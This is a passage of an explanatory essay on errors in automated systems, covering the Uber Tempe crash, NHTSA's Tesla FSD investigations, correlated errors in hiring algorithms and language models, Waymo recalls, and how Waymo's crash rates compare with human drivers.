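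With 1.5 seconds left, the woman was partly in the SUV's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right, based on a forecast that she would stay still. Three tenths of a second later, it again classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would be fully in the SUV's path. There was no longer room to steer around her.

Uber had written a rule for this situation, called action suppression, because false alarms might make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but nothing alerted her that the second had begun.

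The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. When the operator took the wheel, the SUV was travelling at 39 mph, about 6 mph below its peak speed, mostly because it was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction.

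The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the braking hardware could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The SUV missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so real equipment might have done worse.

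The last safeguard was the operator. A camera inside the car showed that in the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the woman, and lasted 5 seconds. In a test on the same road at the same time of night, a police officer driving the SUV slowly could see a stand-in pedestrian from 194 metres away.

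The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it also shows that Uber relied on the operator alone to respond in an emergency. The software's designers expected the operator to handle emergencies, so they allowed the software to wait before braking, and the company had disconnected the only other system that could have braked.

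Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed and considered that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the changes fixed the fault in this crash. But engineers who know how a crash happened can be expected to pass a test based on it, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

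### How much room the car had

The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. If v is the speed and a is a steady rate of braking:

stopping distance = v² / 2a

At 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s, with Uber's limit of 7 m/s²:

17.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 23 metres

The SUV was going a little faster than 40 mph for most of the approach. The table compares the distance left at a steady 40 mph with the distance the SUV would have needed to stop from its recorded speed.

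| Seconds before impact | Distance left at a steady 40 mph | Recorded speed | Distance needed from recorded speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 100 m | 44.3 mph | 28 m |
| 1.2 | 21.5 m | 43.2 mph | 27 m |
| 0.2 | 3.6 m | 40.5 mph | 23 m |

When the radar first detected the woman, the SUV had more than three times the distance it needed to stop. By the time the software forecast a collision, the SUV could no longer stop in time within Uber's braking limits. At the recorded speeds, it had about 22 metres left and needed 27. Even at a steady 40 mph, it would have been about 1.5 metres short.

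These figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and at 5 m/s³ it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². A car starting at 17.9 m/s covers this distance in the meantime:

17.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 23 metres

With Uber's slower build-up, the car is still moving at 13 m/s when it reaches full braking, and it needs another 12 metres to stop. Its total stopping distance is about 35 metres, instead of 23 with instant full braking, so it has to start braking 1.9 seconds before impact rather than 1.3. If the car, travelling at 40 mph, had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, with no delay for action suppression, it would have hit the woman at about 10 mph with instant full braking, but at about 30 mph with Uber's build-up.

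Uber had chosen these limits. Tempe police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, it could have stopped from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres, just within the 22 metres it had left. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the SUV would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The perception error used up more distance than the delay did. At 40 mph, the changing labels and wrong forecasts used up 79 metres over 4.4 seconds, while the one second of action suppression used up 18 metres. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, a car at 40 mph would have had about 46 metres left. If the software had forecast at that moment that she was crossing, the car could have stopped even with both of Uber's limits in place.

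Even late braking can prevent a collision without bringing the car to a stop. In the 17 variations where Volvo's simulated SUV missed the woman, slowing down gave her time to walk clear. When braking can't prevent the collision, the lower speed still makes the injury less severe. Uber's decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable is therefore difficult to justify, except as a precaution against false alarms.

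After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and let the software brake hard even when it could only soften the impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, a speed from which a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres. It had not tested whether the false alarms that had worried its engineers would return at 45 mph.

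### What end-to-end training changes

Some of the faults in Tempe came from rules engineers had written to connect one stage to the next, such as the rule that dropped an object's history when its label changed. Newer systems, such as Waymo's jointly trained one, depend less on such rules. Tesla (2025) describes its approach as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". In a fully end-to-end system, a network turns a series of images into a path, and its developers adjust the whole network at once to improve the path.

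Such a network doesn't have to settle on one label before it forecasts movement. In a case like Tempe, it could carry forward numbers that partly match a pedestrian and partly a cyclist, along with the object's sideways motion. It would keep the object's history even when the most likely label changed. This makes Uber's exact failure less likely, although a network can still lose track of someone who passes behind a parked van.

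The other failures can still occur in a different form. A network trained mostly on ordinary traffic may have had few examples of people pushing bicycles across a wide road at night, and may barely adjust its path when someone does. The result is much the same as if it had never detected the person. Joint training doesn't solve degraded sensing either. If glare hides a car in an image, the rest of the network can't recover it from that image, though earlier frames may help briefly.

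End-to-end networks also make it harder to find out what went wrong. Uber's software had to produce a label and a predicted path for each moment, so the NTSB could read them. An end-to-end network doesn't have to produce labels. Developers often add outputs that list nearby objects or draw them on a screen. These help, but the part of the network that draws a pedestrian may not be the part that determines the path, so a person could appear on the screen and still have too little effect on the steering.

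It can be hard to tell whether a perception error caused a traffic violation, as a separate NHTSA investigation of Tesla's FSD shows. NHTSA opened the investigation, PE25012, in October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document that opened it, cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most of the violations involve cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Some drivers alleged that the car had failed to detect the state of the traffic light and display it correctly, which would be a perception error. But in at least some incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely at the red light and then driven into the junction. The software may have misread the light after stopping, or it may have read the light correctly and planned badly, and the car's behaviour alone isn't enough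 to determine which.

These early reports, many of them drivers' complaints, are not findings of a defect. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. According to Reuters' *U.S. probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles* (2025), Tesla released an FSD update in the week of the announcement but did not immediately comment.

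### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In Tempe, the sensors were working, and Uber's system reported no sensor faults. NHTSA's longer-running investigation of FSD concerns crashes in which the cameras had a poor view of the road. It began in October 2024, when *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla hit and killed a pedestrian.

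That first stage, PE24031, lasted 17 months. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002) that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It published one document closing the first stage and another opening the second, both again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, still with one death.

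When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to existing cars as a software update. NHTSA later asked about the system's training data, "cutoff point" and false alarms, which suggests that it works as a classifier. It would estimate from camera images whether visibility is poor and trigger a response when the estimate exceeds a cutoff. Like an employer's cutoff, this one involves a compromise. If it is low, drivers get warnings whenever the sun is in front of them and may learn to ignore them, but a high cutoff leaves drivers without a warning in some conditions where the cameras can barely see.

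Like a confidence score, such a classifier uses no outside evidence. Strong glare leaves an obvious white patch, but thin fog can make a distant grey car fade into a grey road, so the image may look much like one of an empty road. A radar echo from a car that doesn't appear in the images would be independent evidence that something was wrong.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late to react. In all of these further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility had led to these failures, and the driver did not know in time that they had become likely.

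An alert immediately before a crash is of little use because the driver needs time to react and the car needs time to brake. To stop for a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v with deceleration a must start braking at least v/2a seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. At 30 m/s (67 mph) and 7 m/s², that is 2.1 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before impact, when the obstacle is still 108 metres away. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving in the same direction, the driver needs less time, because the car only has to lose the difference in speed.

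Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which implies that it would probably have made no difference to the other six. Even in those three, an earlier alert would not have guaranteed that the driver avoided the crash. In the document opening the second stage, NHTSA extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". At that point it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

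The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. A crash is counted only if someone establishes that FSD was on and that visibility was poor, and poor visibility is hard to establish afterwards if the system never registered it. A failure to detect poor visibility can therefore prevent a warning to the driver and also leave the crash unlabelled in Tesla's records. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

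Even a complete count of crashes would not show how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare, because the crash rate also depends on how far people drive with it in those conditions. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It did not ask for mileage by visibility, so Tesla's answer alone would not be enough to calculate that rate.

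In the letter, NHTSA also asks about Tesla's design choices. It requests the messages, tests and reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had earlier given the agency. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras, but has not made its argument public. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update. Without the chime, the alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver who has looked away is more likely to miss it.

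NHTSA also asks whether changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards. Uber faced the same trade-off in 2018, when it accepted a one-second delay to avoid braking for hazards that did not exist. False alarms are dangerous on fast roads, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Drivers also notice false alarms and can complain about them, whereas a driver whose car failed to warn of fog usually gets home safely and never finds out. A company that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to make its system warn too rarely.

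In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the name is accurate, the software works from the camera's raw light readings, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing loses in very bright scenes. Fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked which cars have the capability and whether it would have helped in the nine crashes.

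Tesla also stresses that drivers must supervise the system, which would include taking over when visibility is poor. This is partly reasonable, since a driver can usually see fog through the windscreen. But Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have also encouraged drivers to expect the system to handle such conditions. NHTSA's letter lists 15 public statements, including a post by Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and one by the company that it can drive in whiteouts. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over in fog, especially if the car continues at full speed without an alert.

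In August 2026 NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its questions, including those about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December NHTSA did not appear to have published the answers, announced a recall or closed the investigation. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case would mean by September 2027.

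## When many employers or vehicles share the same error

After the hospital rejects her, the office coordinator can apply elsewhere, but her chances depend partly on whether other employers' tools make the same mistake about her job title. Errors are correlated when a shared cause tends to produce them in the same cases across several users, vehicles or sensors. An error rate measures how often a tool is wrong, not whether several tools are wrong about the same people, so two groups of employers can have equally accurate tools and still treat individual applicants very differently.

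### Ten employers and one applicant

Suppose a suitable person applies to ten employers, and each one wrongly rejects suitable applicants with probability 0.3. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

If ten employers each have an independent 30% chance of rejecting an applicant, the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same cutoff, the chance is 30%, because her first rejection guarantees the other nine.

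If 1,000 suitable people each apply to all ten employers, they receive about 3,000 wrongful rejections in total, whether the employers make independent errors or all use the same model. With independent errors, most people get between one and five rejections, but with the same model, 300 people get ten each and the other 700 get none. Testing any single employer's accuracy couldn't distinguish these situations.

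Real cases lie between the two. The table adds two invented ones.

| How the ten employers screen | Suitable applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.0006% |
| Different tools with a shared weakness | 0.05% |
| One model, and recruiters reopen a tenth of rejected files | 10% |
| One identical model and cutoff | 30% |

In the second row, half of the applicants have unusual job titles. Every tool rejects them with probability 0.5 and everyone else with probability 0.1, so the average is still 0.3. The chance of ten rejections is (0.5¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰)/2, about 80 times higher than with independent errors, although no two employers use the same model. In the third row, each employer's recruiters check a random tenth of the rejected files. This cuts the chance of ten rejections by about two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, provided the recruiters choose files independently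 and recognise every suitable applicant they check.

The effect of an error also depends on each employer's settings. The hospital gave relevant experience a weight of 0.5, so underestimating the office coordinator's experience lowered her score by 0.35 points. With a weight of 0.2, the same mistake would lower it by only 0.14 points. If employers use identical scores but different cutoffs, she fails at all of them only if her score is below the lowest cutoff.

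### When a better tool makes hiring worse

When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can cause harm even when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use either its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

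When two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the firm that hires second is at a disadvantage because it gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it may still get that evaluator's first choice, because the two rankings can disagree about who is best. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about this, the first choice in either is better on average than the second. Under this assumption, the second firm does better on average with a separate ranking, even if that ranking is slightly less accurate.

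"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one applicant, using either the same algorithm or their own human evaluators. It proves that however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the evaluators can improve hiring even when both firms use it.

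Later theoretical work suggests that the loss is usually limited. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss a result that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent tools, the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what the firms achieve. Firms could therefore lose up to half the possible value, which would be serious, but they say the loss can be much smaller outside extreme cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve drastically when firms act strategically on a shared algorithm's output instead of just following it. For example, a firm that expects its rivals to pursue the top candidate could approach someone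 lower on the list.

Hedden and Raghavan also simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Employers using separate tools chose better candidates than employers sharing one ordinary tool, because the separate tools together had more independent information. A shared tool that averaged all the separate estimates led to slightly better choices still. This suggests that the problem is lost information, which a shared tool could in principle avoid. In practice, its developer would have to collect everything the separate employers know, which may cost too much.

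### Whether rejection everywhere is a separate wrong

These models measure the quality of the people hired and leave out the harm to a suitable applicant whom ten employers reject. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that exclusion on this scale raises a separate moral problem. In their view, one employer that uses a pointless criterion does not wrong an applicant merely by being arbitrary, since employers have no general duty to choose efficiently. Discrimination is wrong for other reasons. But if many employers use the same criterion, it can keep someone out of many jobs, and that requires a justification. A pointless criterion provides no justification, and even a useful one may not provide enough.

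Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing a tool does not change the number of jobs. In their example, three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share one random ranking, a given candidate ends up without a job in two of the six possible orders. If they use two separate random rankings, this happens in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one third either way. A shared ranking can even help the runner-up, who becomes the second firm's first choice once the first firm has hired the top candidate.

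Monoculture doesn't necessarily put more people out of work. The 30% in the ten-employer example refers to people who fail every screening, but people who pass a screening may still not get a job. If there are more suitable applicants than jobs, shared errors mainly affect which applicants miss out.

It still matters if the same person is rejected year after year because of the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a decent tool would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance, but the office coordinator can't build up a record in a job that nobody gives her. They add that separate tools can also keep excluding someone. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job, even if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

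Hedden and Raghavan take seriously the related problem that a shared tool may explore too little. In another simulation, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options of unknown quality, always picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, a run of bad luck could make people permanently stop choosing the better option. Splitting people into groups with separate records made the whole population more likely to identify the better option. This suggests that employers with different hiring tools are more likely to discover that an office coordinator can run a payroll.

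### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the pattern outcome homogenisation: the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it as a ratio:

homogenisation = observed rate of failure everywhere / rate expected from independent decisions

A ratio of 1 means that failure everywhere is no more common than it would be by chance. In the ten-employer example, the ratio is about 80 for the tools with a shared weakness and about 51,000 for the identical model. In experiments on three datasets, training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task, so tools with a common origin don't always fail the same people.

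The main evidence from actual hiring comes from pymetrics, a company whose tools assess applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The researchers treated a score below 0.5 as a rejection, because employers with thousands of applications were unlikely to consider those applicants further. In practice, some clients used more categories, such as red, yellow and green.

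The models rejected an average of 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied by position. The study's own comparison used each position's actual rejection rate and also found that significantly more people were rejected everywhere than would be expected by chance.

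Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers. Errors shared between employers probably came more often from reused data, because pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and used them again for later applications. Playing the games badly once could therefore affect nearly a year of applications, even to employers with different models.

The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which others had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there matched what independent decisions would produce. But that experiment's CVs were meant to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even perfect tools would repeatedly reject someone unsuitable for every job they sought, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the pymetrics pattern came from errors. The 2026 study had no independent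 measure of applicants' quality, so its 4% is the rate of shared rejection, whether justified or not. The rate of wrongful rejection everywhere could be much lower.

Applying more widely would also have helped. The researchers ran 495 pymetrics models on 939 of the applicants, and even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. When they limited the simulation to jobs connected by shared applicants, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

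### Why different language models make the same mistakes

An employer might try to avoid shared errors by choosing a different language model from its competitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much difference this makes. They compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

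Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, far fewer than with a single model but far more than with independent rankings. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the job, so the 20% isn't a false rejection rate either.

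In a further simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, sharing a model had some benefits. The applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sharing also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 employers instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all employers used the same model, but raised it about sevenfold when employers ranked applicants at random. Employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the newest model from each company. The newest models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, but in this simulation their better accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

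Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied where the agreement comes from by comparing each of ten open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for vacancies in 76 occupations. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

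Better matching probably caused most of the increase. After post-training, the models' choices followed candidates' skills, degrees and previous job titles more closely, and one of two candidates has to lose each comparison. But the models also came to share a bias against older people. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. Applicants can more easily escape a gap of a few points at one employer if other employers don't have it, but eight of the ten models moved in the same direction. The test used short profiles and models with at most 35 billion parameters, so the gap could differ for full CVs or larger models.

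### One software version in thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software version are much more likely than human drivers to all misread the same road sign. Suppose 200 robotaxis each pass the same 100 roadworks, and 1% of these passes end with a car in a closed lane. If the errors are independent, an average of two cars enter the closed lane at each site, and about 87% of sites have at least one incident. If the error depends entirely on the layout of the cones, all 200 cars enter the closed lane at one site and none do at the other 99.

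The total is 200 incidents in both cases, but the shared error is harder to find before release. Engineers who tested the software on 20 of the 100 layouts would have an 80% chance of missing the one that causes the failure, however many times they repeated each test. Real fleets fall between these extremes, because traffic, light and the car's position change what the sensors record.

Waymo's recent recalls show how a shared error can affect a whole fleet. A recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect and may be a software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale,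 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's motor vehicle regulator said three Waymo cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

Eleven cars are a tiny part of the fleet, but Waymo recalled the rest because they ran the same driving system and could make the same mistake. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many closed lanes Waymo's cars had passed safely, as well as the number of incidents.

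Shared software also has an advantage, since one update can correct every car, while nobody can retrain thousands of human drivers overnight. But the company must first learn of the error, find what triggers it and write an update that works without causing new errors. The November recalls met these conditions only in part. The Machine Record cites a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for the problem with emergency commands. Hale reports that no final fix was ready for the problem with closed lanes, so the cars were staying off freeways. Central control also lets a company take a whole fleet off one type of road, though Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways days before the recalls.

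An update may also fix only part of a problem. Waymo had already issued a recall after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The later incidents may have had a different cause, but cars were still entering closed parts of freeways after the earlier recall. An update can also spread a new error as widely as a fix, which is a reason to try it on a few cars first.

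A company that supplies screening tools could likewise correct one model for all its clients. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared tool may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes all come from a single ranking. But someone has to notice the error first, and a false rejection is much harder to notice than a robotaxi driving in a closed lane.

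## Whether automated decisions do more harm than human ones

Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and recruiters overlooked suitable applicants long before they had screening tools. A list of a system's errors therefore can't show whether it does more harm than the people it would replace. The usual argument for wider use compares the two:

1. People also make harmful mistakes at the task.
2. The system makes fewer of them on average.
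3. The comparison measures people and the system fairly.
4. So wider use of the system reduces harm.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated condition: the system must replace people like those in the comparison, in similar circumstances.

### How often people get it wrong

An estimated 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven, the second-lowest rate on record. Fatal crashes are very rare per mile, but the total is large because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year.

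For hiring, the best evidence of human error comes from correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers invented applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. In an experiment with 83,000 applications, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters also found a gap in favour of white names, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

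These studies detect discrimination but not other false rejections. They also measure only an employer's first response, so they show that human screening is flawed but not that software would do better.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has the longest record of driving with nobody at the wheel, at 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It compares its cars' crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

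| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but no uncertainty in the human rate. With only three serious crashes, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the interval for the reduction is wide, though even its lower end is a large reduction.

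The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had about 404. For crashes involving pedestrians, the figures were 7 for Waymo and 93 for human drivers. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

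### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo chose the method and published the results, which is a reason to check them closely. The company has published its methods in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, and lets anyone download the crash list and mileage.

Human and automated crash rates are hard to compare because people don't report every crash to the police, while NHTSA requires companies to report even minor ones involving automated vehicles. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any unreported crashes in those categories would make its cars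 look worse than they are.

Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead by using the wrong unit. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet counts every crash that any of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is, relative to human drivers.

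The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Its researchers read the reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Allowing for chance in the crash count puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

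IIHS's estimate is lower than Waymo's partly because it includes crashes that only damaged property and covers an earlier period. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's. IIHS did its own analysis, but it had to rely on the operators' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo volunteers. No other operator provides that mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for the rest.

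The wording of those reports could affect the result. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model make similar judgements about 2,450 incidents. Of 512 crashes where a separate data field named a police agency, the model labelled 240 as not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the operator's description didn't mention the police. IIHS used human readers, whose error rate may have been quite different. Even if they had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 36% below the human one, so this weakness could shrink the advantage but is unlikely to remove it.

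Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. One known problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. In the 167 driverless crashes Jang studied, someone was hurt in 28%, against 66% of comparable human crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

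This seriously corrects claims about how severe driverless crashes are, but it matters less for claims about how often they happen. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did.

Waymo's benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo included a separate comparison with newer cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Nobody has the mileage figures needed for a similar comparison with sober, attentive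 drivers.

### Why deaths need far more data

None of these comparisons shows whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Suppose human drivers have r deaths per mile, and a fleet with the same death rate drives n miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance that it has none is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that a fleet without a death beats the human rate, this chance must be no more than 5%. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that requires:

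n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / 0.000000012 ≈ 250 million miles

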